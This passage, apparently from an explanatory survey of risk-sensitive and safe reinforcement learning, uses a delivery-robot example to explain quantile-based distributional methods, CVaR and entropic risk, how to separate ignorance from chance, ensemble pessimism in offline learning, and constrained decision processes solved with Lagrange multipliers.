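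The number of estimates also matters. With only five, the lowest level would be 10%, all five estimates would rise to 10, and the crash would disappear from the robot's predictions. QR-DQN used 200 estimates on Atari, so its lowest level was 0.25%. Even after unlimited training, those estimates would not reflect a disaster with less than a one in 400 chance per trip.

In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) remove the fixed list of levels. Their network, IQN, takes the state and a level between 0 and 1, and outputs the corresponding quantile for each action. Each training update draws new levels at random and applies the same kind of quantile rule. Precision depends on the size of the network and the amount of training. A designer can ask for the 0.1% quantile without adding an output for it, although the network still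 has to learn that quantile from very few examples.

### Reading a risk measure from the quantiles

The robot can easily calculate risk measures from its 20 estimates for the short route. The average of all 20 is the mean, 7. The average of the lowest two, −50 and 10, is the CVaR at the 10% level, −20. With IQN, the agent estimates this CVaR by averaging the network's outputs at random quantile levels between 0 and 0.1. Other risk measures weight the quantiles differently. Dabney and colleagues tested one, named after the actuarial researcher Shaun Wang, that emphasises the low quantiles but still gives some weight to the high ones, which CVaR ignores.

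An engineer can therefore read several risk figures from one trained network. In a task with many steps, however, these figures apply only if the agent keeps following the policy it has learned. If it starts choosing later actions by a different risk measure, the distribution of its returns will change, and the network must learn the new distribution.

In the IQN experiments, Dabney and colleagues trained agents with several risk measures on six Atari games and compared their average scores. Two risk-averse versions did much better than the risk-neutral one in Asterix and Assault. The more cautious of the two, which used CVaR at the 10% level, did somewhat worse in Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking version did clearly worse in three of the six games. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may help an agent stay alive longer, which often brings more points. The results are evidence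 that caution can raise an average score, but they don't show how badly the agents did in their worst episodes.

As Bellemare and colleagues emphasise, these distributions also describe only the chance in the environment, not the agent's ignorance of it. If the robot has made a thousand safe trips on one road and ten on another, its estimated distributions for both may put nearly all the probability on a return of 10, so the robot can't tell from them which road it has tested more.

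### Why caution at each step does not add up

An agent with a learned distribution can easily pick the action with the highest CVaR in every state, but doing so does not generally maximise the CVaR of the whole return. In Gagne and Dayan's two-decision problem, an agent that does this refuses the gamble at the second choice, so its whole return has a CVaR of 0 instead of the 0.7 that the best plan achieves. This can happen even if its estimates are perfectly accurate, because they describe only future rewards and omit the bad luck the agent has already had by the second choice.

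The same rule does not maximise iterated CVaR either. In the icy-mornings example, an agent that compares the CVaR of whole distributions takes the short route, although iterated CVaR favours the long one. The rule is therefore too bold for iterated CVaR, even though it is too cautious for the other objective. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) credits Lim and Malik (2022) with a counterexample showing that this popular strategy reaches neither optimum.

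Lim and Malik's remedy gives the agent a threshold that it updates as rewards arrive and uses to judge its remaining options. Under their new update, an agent that has found the best CVaR policy will keep it. But *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that they do not prove that an agent that starts with a different policy will reach the best one. It adds that the threshold comes from the learned distribution, so errors in that distribution can also lead the agent away from the best policy.

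Two other approaches avoid the problem. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) returns to the budget method and learns one value for each combination of state, budget and action, without storing return distributions. Each training episode starts with a random budget. The algorithm provably converges under standard conditions, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every ordinary state. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) estimates the distribution of the whole discounted cost under the current policy. It then changes the policy in the direction that improves the CVaR of that cost, rather than using the distribution to pick the safest-looking action in each state.

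### What planning with distributions can optimise

The failure with CVaR is part of a general limit. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an ideal planner that knows the environment and stores every return distribution exactly. It works backwards from the last step, and in each state it keeps the action whose return distribution scores best on the objective and passes that distribution back to earlier states. They prove that for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous objectives that always lead this planner to the best policy are the mean and exponential utility, the basis of entropic risk.

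The proof starts from two properties that the objective must have. The first is independence, also used in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The planner chooses an action in each state before mixing that state's returns with those of the other states that chance might have produced, so the better action must stay better after the mixing. The second is translation. The planner chooses without using the reward the agent earned before reaching the state, so adding the same amount to every return must not reverse a preference. Independence and continuity leave only expected utilities, and of these only linear and exponential utilities have the translation property.

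| Objective | Independence | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic risk | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR | No | Yes |
| Mean minus a variance penalty | No | Yes |
| Mean of returns capped at 6 | Yes | No |

The last row is the objective from return capping. With a cap of 6, the robot prefers the long route. After an earlier loss of 10 points, its total would be −4 by the long route and either 0 or −60 by the short route, with a mean of −3. The robot should now prefer the short route, but a planner with no record of the earlier loss has no basis for switching.

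A planner that works step by step can optimise the mean or the entropic risk while storing only one number per state. Storing whole distributions therefore does not let it optimise any other objectives exactly. Marthe and colleagues conclude that the practical advantages of distributional learning must come from elsewhere.

Distributions are more useful for judging a policy that someone has already chosen. If the agent approximates them with N quantiles at every step, the error in its CVaR over the worst fraction τ of outcomes is at most

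(1/τ) × H × D / 2N

where H is the number of steps and D is the width of the range of returns. For a single trip by the short route, with 200 quantiles and τ at 10%, the limit is 10 × 60/400 = 1.5 points. Longer tasks usually have a wider range of returns as well as more steps, so the limit can grow with the square of the number of steps. Marthe and colleagues found this pattern in a test with 70 random rewards in a row, although the actual errors were smaller than the limit. These figures cover only the error from approximating the distributions, since the planner in the test knew the true probabilities. An engineer who wants only the variance does not need distributions at all, because a planner can calculate it exactly from the mean return and the mean squared return.

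### What a running total adds

The planner of Marthe and colleagues fails on CVaR and capped returns because it has no access to past rewards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds these rewards to the state as a "stock", which is the budget of Wang and colleagues with its sign reversed. The agent also divides the stock by the discount factor after each step, which keeps past and future rewards on the same scale.

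If the agent can observe the stock, planning over distributions can optimise any expected utility in a task with a limited number of steps and no discounting. For example, the designer can ask the agent to maximise the probability of a return above a threshold, or to finish as close as possible to a target. With discounting, the objective must also rank options in the same order after all the totals are multiplied by the discount factor. For tasks that may never end, the guarantees of Ávila Pires and colleagues also require that a small change in the distribution never causes a large change in the score. The CVaR method and the distance to a target meet these conditions.

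They show what can go wrong without the last condition. At each step, an agent can either collect a reward of 1, which ends the task, or wait and receive nothing. It aims to maximise the probability of a return above zero. Waiting once and then collecting is as good as collecting now, because the discounted reward is still positive. A planner that knows the best policy's return distribution may therefore choose to wait. But the same comparison applies at every later step, so the agent can end up never collecting the reward.

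For CVaR, the running total matters more than the distributions, since the budget methods work without them. Distributions do help with some objectives that are not expected utilities. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that in tasks with a limited number of steps, planning with both distributions and a stock can optimise some objectives that planning with a stock and single values cannot. Whether this is also possible in discounted tasks without a time limit is an open question.

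They also combined the stock with QR-DQN in an agent called DηN and tested it in small grid environments and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could finish with different scores within a range, depending on the stock the researchers gave it. An ordinary agent would try to score as much as possible. The experiment shows that an agent can control its return in a fairly complex game, although hitting a chosen score in Pong is a different task from avoiding a rare disaster.

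### Benefits for agents that ignore risk

People often support distributional learning with two separate claims: that the distribution helps an agent handle risk, and that learning it produces a better agent even if the agent acts only on the mean. The well-known Atari results support the second claim. C51, QR-DQN and the standard version of IQN all choose the action with the highest mean return, so a robot using any of them could predict the crash correctly and still take the short route.

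The distributional agents still scored much higher than DQN. In the comparison by Dabney and colleagues across 57 Atari games, DQN's median score was 79% of a human player's, while C51 reached 178%, QR-DQN 193% and IQN 218%. The median is a better guide than the mean, which a few games can dominate. Bellemare and colleagues lowered C51's mean score from 1010% to 701% after finding that evaluation runs in a single game, Atlantis, had gone on too long. The comparison also does not completely isolate the effect of learning the distribution, because QR-DQN and DQN use different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights.

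The distribution's benefit is surprising because these agents use only its mean. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compared an ordinary learner with a distributional one given the same experience. They proved that when each learner stores a separate entry for every state and action, the mean of the learned distribution usually equals the ordinary learner's estimate after every update.

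The robot that became cautious after its first crash illustrates the proof. Its ordinary estimate for the short route fell from 7 to 1.3. A distributional learner would keep 90% of the weight on its old distribution and put the other 10% on −50, giving a mean of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−50) = 1.3. Both learners therefore switch to the long route after the same trip. In this setting, learning the distribution doesn't make the estimates of the mean less noisy or improve the choice of actions.

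Lyle and colleagues proved the same equivalence for a distributional method whose predictions are weighted sums of fixed features of the state. It can break down when the learner is a neural network. Their proofs cover distributions with fixed possible returns, as in C51, but not the quantile methods. The experiments largely agreed with the theory:

- In a grid of 12 by 12 squares, ordinary learning and the equivalent distributional method performed identically when they started from the same random seed.
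- With fixed features, the ordinary learner was faster at balancing a pole on a cart and at swinging up a jointed pendulum. The distributional learners also suffered more when they had fewer features.
- With neural networks, C51 generally learned faster than DQN, although both eventually reached the same level. Another distributional method did far worse than either on the pendulum.

Lyle and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from better learning in the earlier layers of the network, which turn raw input into useful features. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) is consistent with this. It proves that a related distributional method converges when the features are fixed, but the method's performance guarantee is weaker than the one for learning only the mean.

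One explanation is that predicting a whole distribution gives the network more to learn from each experience. A network that predicts only the mean can treat two game positions alike if their averages match, even if one is safe and the other risky. Predicting their distributions requires features that distinguish the two positions. Bellemare and colleagues also suggest that distributions give the network a more stable target and make its policy less likely to switch back and forth. In Space Invaders, C51 kept the returns from losing the game separate from those from surviving, whereas an ordinary learner would have averaged them into a value that never occurs.

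Dabney and colleagues tested whether extra predictions explain IQN's improvement over DQN by varying how many quantile levels IQN used in each update. Using more levels greatly improved its early scores. But even with only one level, when IQN makes no more predictions per update than DQN, its long-term score on six games was about three times DQN's. Extra predictions within each update can therefore explain only part of the improvement, though even the one-level version learns about many levels during training.

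Some neuroscientists think that brains also learn distributions. Dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In 2020, Dabney and a group of neuroscientists presented evidence from mice that different neurons measure this difference against different predictions. The same reward can fall below one neuron's prediction and exceed another's, so together the neurons carry a range of predictions. The quantile update produces a similar range, because each estimate weights positive and negative errors in a different ratio. If brains do work this way, distributional learning is at least workable for an animal that must learn from limited experience, but that would not show that a machine needs it to be careful. An animal might learn faster because it predicts a range of rewards and still, like C51, choose by the average.

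## The view that the missing estimate is of ignorance

Suppose the delivery robot's long route crosses a bridge. In training, the robot crossed it 98 times and earned 6 points each time. If the bridge becomes unsafe after deployment, an agent that maximises CVaR will still drive onto it, just as it would have taken the flooded route in winter. Making the agent more risk-averse would not help, because even the worst return recorded on that route is 6.

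The 98 crossings are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A bridge that failed on 3% of crossings would survive 98 in a row about one time in twenty. At that failure rate, if a collapse scores −50, the long route's true CVaR at the 10% level would be −10.8. Some researchers therefore want the agent to estimate its own ignorance, so that it can hold back or ask for help where it knows little.

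More crossings would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the failure rate, but not about whether the bridge is still in the same condition. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates uncertainty about whether the training data still apply from the rest of epistemic uncertainty.

### Dividing the variance

An agent that holds back only where it is ignorant has to separate ignorance from chance. Consider again the robot that thinks the short route is equally likely to be sound, with no crashes, or faulty, with a 10% chance of a crash. The variance of its return is 171. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, divide such a variance by comparing the means of the possible models:

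Var[G] = Varₘ(E[G | m]) + Eₘ(Var[G | m])

Here m is one of the models the agent considers possible. The first term is the variance of the models' means, which measures ignorance. The means are 10 and 4, each 3 points from the overall mean of 7, so this term is 9. The second term is the average variance within a model, which measures chance. The sound route has a variance of 0 and the faulty one 324, so the average is 162.

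Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the models' quantiles instead. Suppose each model lists ten returns, one for each tenth of the outcomes from worst to best:

1. The models agree on nine of the ten returns. For the worst tenth, one lists 10 and the other −50, which have a variance of 900.
2. The average of these variances over all ten positions is 90, which is the measure of ignorance.
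3. Averaging the two lists gives −20 for the worst tenth and 10 for the others. The variance within this averaged list is 81, which is the measure of chance.

Depeweg and colleagues also split uncertainty using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. This split gives a third answer when applied to whether the robot crashes.

| Method | Chance | Ignorance | Ignorance as a share of the total |
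|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, comparing means | 162 | 9 | 5% |
| Variance, comparing quantiles | 81 | 90 | 53% |
| Entropy, in bits | 0.234 | 0.052 | 18% |

The answers differ because the methods measure different disagreements. The models' means are only 6 points apart, but their worst tenths are 60 points apart. If one model predicted a guaranteed return of 4 and the other predicted the faulty route's returns, which also average 4, comparing means would give an ignorance estimate of zero, while comparing quantiles would give 81. The entropy split depends only on the probability of a crash, so it would not change if crashes were a hundred times worse.

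If ignorance means uncertainty that more data would remove, the comparison of means is the right one. Learning whether the route is sound would leave a variance of either 0 or 324. The average of these is 162, which is 9 below the current variance, so the expected reduction is 9. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* bases its division on expected reductions of this kind. But a designer who worries about rare disasters may prefer the comparison of quantiles, because it reflects disagreement about the worst outcomes. A rule that stopped the robot whenever its ignorance exceeded 50 would keep it off the short route if ignorance were measured by quantiles, but not if it were measured by means.

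The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in trained networks. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests in which estimates of chance detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of ignorance did.

### Measuring disagreement

All these splits require a set of plausible models. The usual way to get one is to train an ensemble of neural networks on the same data, starting each with different random weights. Often the networks are also trained on the data in a different order or on different samples of it. Their predictions should be similar where there is plenty of data, but may differ where the networks have to extrapolate. The standard deviation of the predictions serves as the estimate of ignorance.

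Suppose five networks each predict a value of 6 for a familiar road. On a bridge covered in snow, four still predict 6, while the fifth has learned to associate snow with crashes and predicts −50. The average is −5.2 and the standard deviation is 22.4. If an agent subtracts one standard deviation from the average, it values the crossing at −27.6.

Clements and colleagues reduce the computation by using only two networks. They estimate ignorance as half the average squared difference between the networks' quantiles, and chance as the covariance of those quantiles. For the doubtful short route, two randomly drawn models are the same half the time, so the estimate of ignorance is 0 half the time and 180 otherwise. It averages to the correct value of 90, but the estimate from any single pair is off by 90.

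In a test of the method on a small grid, the agent could take a safe path or walk along a cliff edge, with a 5% chance of a gust blowing it off. The edge had an expected return of 4.8, and the safe path always returned 4. The agent subtracted half the standard deviation due to chance from each action's value, so it learned to take the safe path. A version that used the whole spread of one network's quantiles as its estimate of chance also learned this, but more slowly and with more falls, because that spread also reflects some ignorance.

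In this experiment, the agent avoided risks that came from chance but explored where it was ignorant. It added random noise to each action's value, with more noise where the networks disagreed, so it tried uncertain actions more often. This makes sense in training, where a fall only restarts the game. A robot on a real bridge should usually avoid uncertain actions, so an estimate of ignorance alone doesn't determine how an agent should behave.

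### Taking the lowest estimate

Many learning algorithms already use disagreement to make their value estimates more pessimistic. SAC and TD3, like rsEAC, train two critics and use the lower estimate, because an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overvalued. Nauman and Cygan (2023), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, write this as

min(Q₁, Q₂) = ½(Q₁ + Q₂) − ½|Q₁ − Q₂|

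The first term is the average of the critics' estimates and the second is their standard deviation. If two critics' estimates for the short route are 10 and 4, the lower estimate is 7 − 3 = 4.

Nauman and Cygan find an exponential utility behind this pessimism. It gives a score of roughly the average of the critics' estimates minus a constant times their variance. With estimates of 10 and 4 and a constant of one third, the score is 7 − 9/3 = 4, the same as the lower estimate. But with estimates of 13 and 1, taking the lower one subtracts 6 points from the average, while the formula subtracts 12. The correspondence is loose, but it shows that pessimism about ignorance can fit within expected utility theory. This utility applies to uncertain estimates of an average return, whereas entropic risk applies to the return itself.

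Pessimism matters more when an agent has to learn from a fixed set of records, which researchers call offline reinforcement learning. If the records contain no trips over the bridge, the agent may overestimate that route and cannot test it. *UNIQ* (2026) describes MOPO, an algorithm that trains an ensemble of models of the environment and learns from simulated experience with a reduced reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × (standard deviation of the models' predictions)

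The designer chooses λ, and a value that suits one task may not suit another because the scale of the disagreement varies between tasks. Another approach ends a simulated episode with a large penalty when the models disagree too much.

SAC-N, an offline version of SAC, trains N critics and uses their lowest estimate. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this is roughly the same as subtracting a fixed number of standard deviations from the average estimate. The paper got better estimates by penalizing actions inside the data differently from those outside it.

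### Sets of plausible values

Taking the lowest estimate for each action separately can make an agent too pessimistic. Suppose one critic values the short route at 10 and the long one at 2, while another values them at 4 and 8. SAC-N scores the short route at 4 and the long one at 2, although neither critic gives both routes such low values. A robot that chose its route by tossing a coin would average 6 under either critic's estimates, but SAC-N would score this policy at 3.

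Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the separate minimums with a set of plausible combinations of values, one value per action. Their algorithm, Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic (ERSAC), works as follows:

1. For each state, collect the critics' estimates for all actions.
2. Build a set around these estimates.
3. Find the combination in the set that gives the current policy the lowest average value.
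4. Use that value to train the critics, and change the policy to improve its value under the worst combination.

The shape of the set determines how pessimistic the agent is. A box that allows every action to have its lowest value at once reproduces SAC-N. The convex hull allows only mixtures of the critics' actual estimates, so it scores the coin toss at 6. An ellipsoid uses the average estimates and the way they vary together, and it scores a policy as

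average value − Υ × (standard deviation of the policy's value across critics)

where Υ (upsilon) sets the size of the ellipsoid. Chenreddy and Delage got the best results from ellipsoids that covered 90% of the estimates, probably because these excluded the most extreme critics. They also tested a version with an Epinet, a single network that takes a random input and produces a different set of estimates for each one, which is cheaper than training many critics.

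The sets helped most when data were scarce. With 1,000 recorded steps of Lunar Lander, SAC-N reached a score of 69, the convex hull 74 and the 90% ellipsoid 97, where 100 is the score of a reference policy. With 100,000 steps, the scores were 98, 100 and 104. In CartPole, all three reached 100 with the larger dataset. These scores are average returns, so they show that modelling ignorance better can improve performance, but not how often the agents caused harm.

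### One risk measure for both kinds

An agent can be averse to ignorance about its environment but indifferent to the risk in gambles whose odds it knows. In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) object to methods that apply a risk measure only to uncertainty about the environment. Their method applies the same measure twice, first to the returns within each possible environment and then to the resulting scores across environments.

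With entropic risk at an α of 0.04, the sound version of the short route scores 10 and the faulty one scores −7.4. Applying the same measure to these two scores gives −0.2, so the robot takes the long route. A robot averse only to ignorance would first average the returns within each version, which gives 10 and 4. The entropic risk of these averages is 6.8, so the robot would take the short route.

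Entropic risk depends on the scale of the rewards, so Hau and colleagues also use entropic value at risk (EVaR). They compute it by calculating the entropic risk for many values of α, subtracting from each a penalty that shrinks as α grows, and keeping the highest result. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level, and an agent can optimise it by solving a series of ordinary entropic problems.

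Hau and colleagues compared policies on three standard problems by their EVaR at the 1% level. In a river-swimming task, RASR scored 50, four methods averse only to ignorance scored between 34 and 45, and a risk-neutral method scored 7. In a population-control task, where ignorance was large but had little effect on the return, RASR scored −7,020, the risk-neutral method scored −7,259, and the four methods averse only to ignorance scored −8,628 or below. This shows that an agent can do much worse by guarding against ignorance that hardly affects its return. The comparison favours RASR because EVaR is the objective it optimises, although they report that it also did better on CVaR and value at risk.

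### Caution without a list of dangers

The methods so far can make an agent pessimistic about what it doesn't know. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) ask whether this pessimism leads to recognisably careful behaviour when nobody has told the agent which actions are safe.

In their first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 point if correct and nothing otherwise. The eleventh, called asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training on digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters and receives no further reward. An ordinary agent responds to these pictures by guessing a digit. Since each action's reward for a given image never varies, a method that avoids only random variation in reward has nothing to avoid.

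Their algorithm applies a risk measure to the agent's ignorance:

1. Train 2,000 networks to predict the reward of each action on the digits.
2. For the new image, draw N of these networks at random and find the k networks that predict the lowest reward for the current policy.
3. Average the predictions of these k networks and shift the policy towards the actions that would have done better under that average.
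4. Repeat with new networks for 100 rounds.

When k equals N, the agent maximises its average predicted reward. When N is large, the objective approximates CVaR over the worst fraction k/N of the models. The most cautious agent used the worst of 20 models. The researchers tested it both with one policy trained on all the new images and with a separate policy for each image.

| Images | Ordinary agent asks for help | Cautious agent, all images together | Cautious agent, one image at a time |
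|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Almost never | Less than 2% | Less than 2% |
| Clothing | About 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | About 1% | 6% | 68% |

The effect was stronger for single images because the algorithm could pick the worst network for that image. When it worked on all images together, it picked the network with the lowest average, which might not be pessimistic about every image. Most of the letters on which the cautious agent did not ask for help look like digits, such as "o", "s" and "l". Its caution did little harm on familiar images, where all agents were right at least 96.9% of the time.

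Later tasks made the careful action less obvious. One offered no help, and naming a higher digit earned more if correct and lost more if wrong. When shown clothing, the more cautious agents tended to choose lower digits. In another task, asking for help earned a small reward only when a signal showed that help was available. The cautious agents asked much more often than the ordinary ones when help was available and never when it wasn't.

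The last task was a driving game. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, so the agents learned that driving fast on the road earned reward. When obstacles appeared on the road in the test, the ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of their networks had extended the penalty for roadside collisions to collisions on the road, and the algorithm gave weight to those networks.

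These results show that an agent can find careful actions without a list of dangers, but it still needs to know something about its options. In a noisy version of the help task with only 1% of the training images, increasing the agent's risk aversion did not make it ask for help, because it had not learned that help brings a steady reward. Designers must also choose k and N. The method handles uncertainty about rewards but assumes the agent knows how its actions change the environment. The current version also works only in small environments.

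In an earlier version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2021) explain why the networks' predictions for asking for help agree. Training usually favours small weights. When an action has a constant reward, the weights connecting the image to that action shrink towards zero, so each network predicts the same constant for every image.

The long route in the bridge example also had a constant reward in training. Networks of this kind would all learn to predict 6 for it, even if the bridge were visibly broken. The cautious agent would then choose the bridge for the same reason that it asks for help.

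### When the models agree and are wrong

Disagreement can warn an agent only if at least some of its models react to the danger. Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this in *Nothing to Disagree About* with a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. They trained an ensemble of three networks to predict what the robot's camera would show next, using features from a fixed image-recognition network. They changed the environment and compared the errors in the block's predicted position with the networks' disagreement. A value of 1 in the table means no change from an identical run in the original environment.

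| Change | Prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | – | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the networks made much larger errors but disagreed less. An alarm based on their disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, compared with 5% when nothing had changed. Changing the lighting increased disagreement the most, although it had no effect on how the block moved.

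Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to how the networks used their input. Each network received the last three camera frames, so it could in principle have detected that the block was sliding further than usual. When they replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the latest one, removing all visible motion, the errors hardly changed, even on the slippery floor. In training, the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, and friction never changed, so the networks did not need to learn to use the block's motion. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not solve the problem if all its members ignored the same information.

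The estimate was still useful in the original environment. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead, but only 0.22 at 15 steps. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar limit with five networks. The correlation between their disagreement and errors in predicted image features was 0.678 near the training data, but 0.027 on data from random actions. Khan and Šiljak trained their networks much less than the original model was trained and tested only one task, so the exact figures may not carry over to other robots. But the released original model also ignored the block's motion, so short training does not explain that part of the result.

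Defenders of ensembles can point to tests in which disagreement rises as inputs become less familiar. As Khan and Šiljak note, the standard tests corrupt images or move the model to a new city or season, so they change what the model sees. A slippery floor may look ordinary and still change the result of every push, and an ensemble has no basis for reacting to a change it can't see. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between unfamiliar states and familiar states with new consequences in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*.

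One remedy is to compare predictions with what happens. On the slippery floor, the gap between the predicted and observed image features roughly doubled. Prashant and colleagues' detector raises an alarm when a transition does not fit those seen in training. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds the distance between the ensemble's estimates and their training target to its measure of ignorance. If every critic values a trip at 6 and the target is −50, their disagreement is zero but the error is 56 points.

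These checks can detect a mistake that all the models share, but only after the agent has experienced some of its consequences. A robot on a slippery floor may still have time to slow down after the first slide, but a robot on a bridge that collapses without warning has no time to react. Khan and Šiljak suggest training models to infer properties such as friction from recent movements, which might give an earlier warning when a change has gradual effects.

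### Whether ignorance should count extra

A Bayesian objects that an agent should not treat ignorance as worse than chance, since for a single trip the doubtful short route is equivalent to one with a known 5% crash risk. Hau and colleagues prove a general version of this equivalence for their method. If the environment's probabilities are redrawn independently at every step, applying entropic risk to both kinds of uncertainty gives the same result as applying it to a single environment with the average probabilities.

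The equivalence can fail if the unknown probabilities stay fixed. Over two trips by the short route, the total has an entropic risk of −0.3 if the robot knows that the crash risk is 5%, or if the route's condition is redrawn before each trip. If the route is either sound on both trips or faulty on both, the entropic risk falls to −3.0, because bad trips are more likely to occur together. A Bayesian agent can account for this by keeping a probability for each possible condition of the route. It still needs to represent its ignorance, but it doesn't add a special penalty for it.

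Such an agent can also do better than a pessimistic one. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) gave agents records from a slot machine that paid out half the time, but none from a second machine. The ensemble disagreed about ten times as much about the second machine as about the first. With a strong enough penalty for disagreement, the pessimistic agent played only the first machine for all 100 rounds. The Bayesian agent briefly tried the second, then kept to whichever was better. It did slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when the second machine was the worse one, and much better when the second machine was the better one.

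Ni and colleagues extended this approach to more realistic tasks with an algorithm called NEUBAY. It was competitive with leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets and beat the best previous results on seven. It did best when the recorded behaviour was poor, because the agent then had more to gain from actions outside the data.

The Bayesian agent in the slot-machine test could experiment safely because each loss was small. A robot that tries a suspect bridge can't switch routes after the bridge collapses. If a collapse is bad enough, a Bayesian agent will avoid the bridge too, but its choice then depends heavily on its initial beliefs about the failure rate. Suppose it starts by considering every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 98 safe crossings, it puts the chance of failure on the next one at 1%. If it instead starts with a 50% belief that the bridge can never fail, and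 otherwise considers every rate equally likely, the same 98 crossings lead it to an estimate of 0.01%, a hundred times lower.

A pessimist can use the less favourable estimate, as the ambiguity-averse agents of Grau-Moya and colleagues do. This protects the robot if the optimistic prior is wrong, but it could also keep the robot off a sound bridge indefinitely. A Bayesian would weight the two priors by how plausible each is. If they start with equal weight, the 98 safe crossings favour the optimistic prior by about 50 to 1, and the estimated chance of failure falls to about one in 3,400.

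Both sides in this dispute can use the same measure of ignorance. NEUBAY trains an ensemble and stops a simulated plan when its members' predictions of what will happen next differ too much, although it does not penalise such differences.

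## The view that safety should be a separate constraint

All the methods so far count a crash as a loss of points. A robot that maximises CVaR treats a trip that scores −50 because of a crash the same as one that scores −50 because of long delays, and a robot that maximises its average score will crash more often if that brings enough fast deliveries. Supporters of the sixth view object that harm is different from low or variable reward. They want the designer to count harm separately and set a limit on it, and the agent to maximise reward within that limit.

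Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, credit Ray, Achiam and Amodei with proposing in 2019 that treating safety as a separate constraint should be the main formalism for safe exploration. The designer then doesn't have to build the trade-off between safety and performance into a single reward. The robot's owner may find it easier to cap crashes at 2% of trips than to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as one crash.

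### A limit on crashes

A constrained Markov decision process adds two things to the ordinary kind: a cost c(s, a), which measures the harm done at each step, and a limit d. If G is the return and C is the total cost of an episode, the agent's task is to

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Suppose the delivery robot now earns 10 for a fast arrival, 6 for a slow one and nothing for a trip that ends in a crash. A crash has a cost of 1, so the expected cost of a trip is the probability of a crash. The short route has an expected return of 9.5 and an expected cost of 0.05, while the long route has a return of 6 and no cost. If the expected cost is limited to 0.02, the robot can't take the short route every time, but it can choose it at random on 40% of trips. Its crash probability is then 2%, and its average return is 7.4.

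The Lagrangian method finds such policies by turning the limit into a penalty and adjusting the size of the penalty during training. The agent maximises

E[G] − λ(E[C] − d)

where the multiplier λ is never negative. Training repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the expected return and the expected cost of the current policy, usually with a separate critic for each.
2. Change the policy to increase the return minus λ times the cost.
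3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit, and lower it if the cost is below.

Without the term λd, which is the same for both routes, the short route scores 9.5 − 0.05λ and the long one scores 6. When λ is below 70, the robot takes the short route and crashes on 5% of trips, so λ rises. When λ is above 70, the robot takes the long route and never crashes, so λ falls. λ ends up hovering around 70, and over the course of training the robot takes the short route about 40% of the time. Depending on when training stops, the final robot may still take the short route every time.

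A penalty of 70 has the same effect as the crash reward of −70 that made the original risk-neutral robot indifferent between the routes, but here the algorithm calculated the figure from the limit. If repairs cut the crash risk to 1%, the robot could always take the short route, and λ would fall to zero.

### Preferences that a limit creates

An ordinary reward can't always replace a limit. With a penalty of 70, both routes and every mixture of them are equally good, so the reward gives the robot no reason to stop at 40%. Bowling and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Csaba Szepesvári. They also show that preferences under a limit can violate continuity as well as independence.

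The robot's 2% limit also violates both conditions. Under this limit, always taking the long route is better than always taking the short one, because the short route's crash probability is too high. If trips by the long route replace 75% of the trips under each policy, the second policy's crash probability becomes 1.25%, which is within the limit. The second policy also has a higher average return than the first, so the preference reverses, which independence forbids.

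The constraint violates continuity. Call the 40% policy A, the long route B and the short route C. A is better than B, and B is better than C, so continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But A is already at the limit, so any mixture that includes C exceeds it and is worse than B.

A defender of constraints can reply that the limit applies to the robot's whole policy. All its trips share one allowance of crashes, so whether the robot may take the short route on one trip should depend on what it does on the others. The limit may also come from a regulator, who has no reason to weigh crashes against delivery times.

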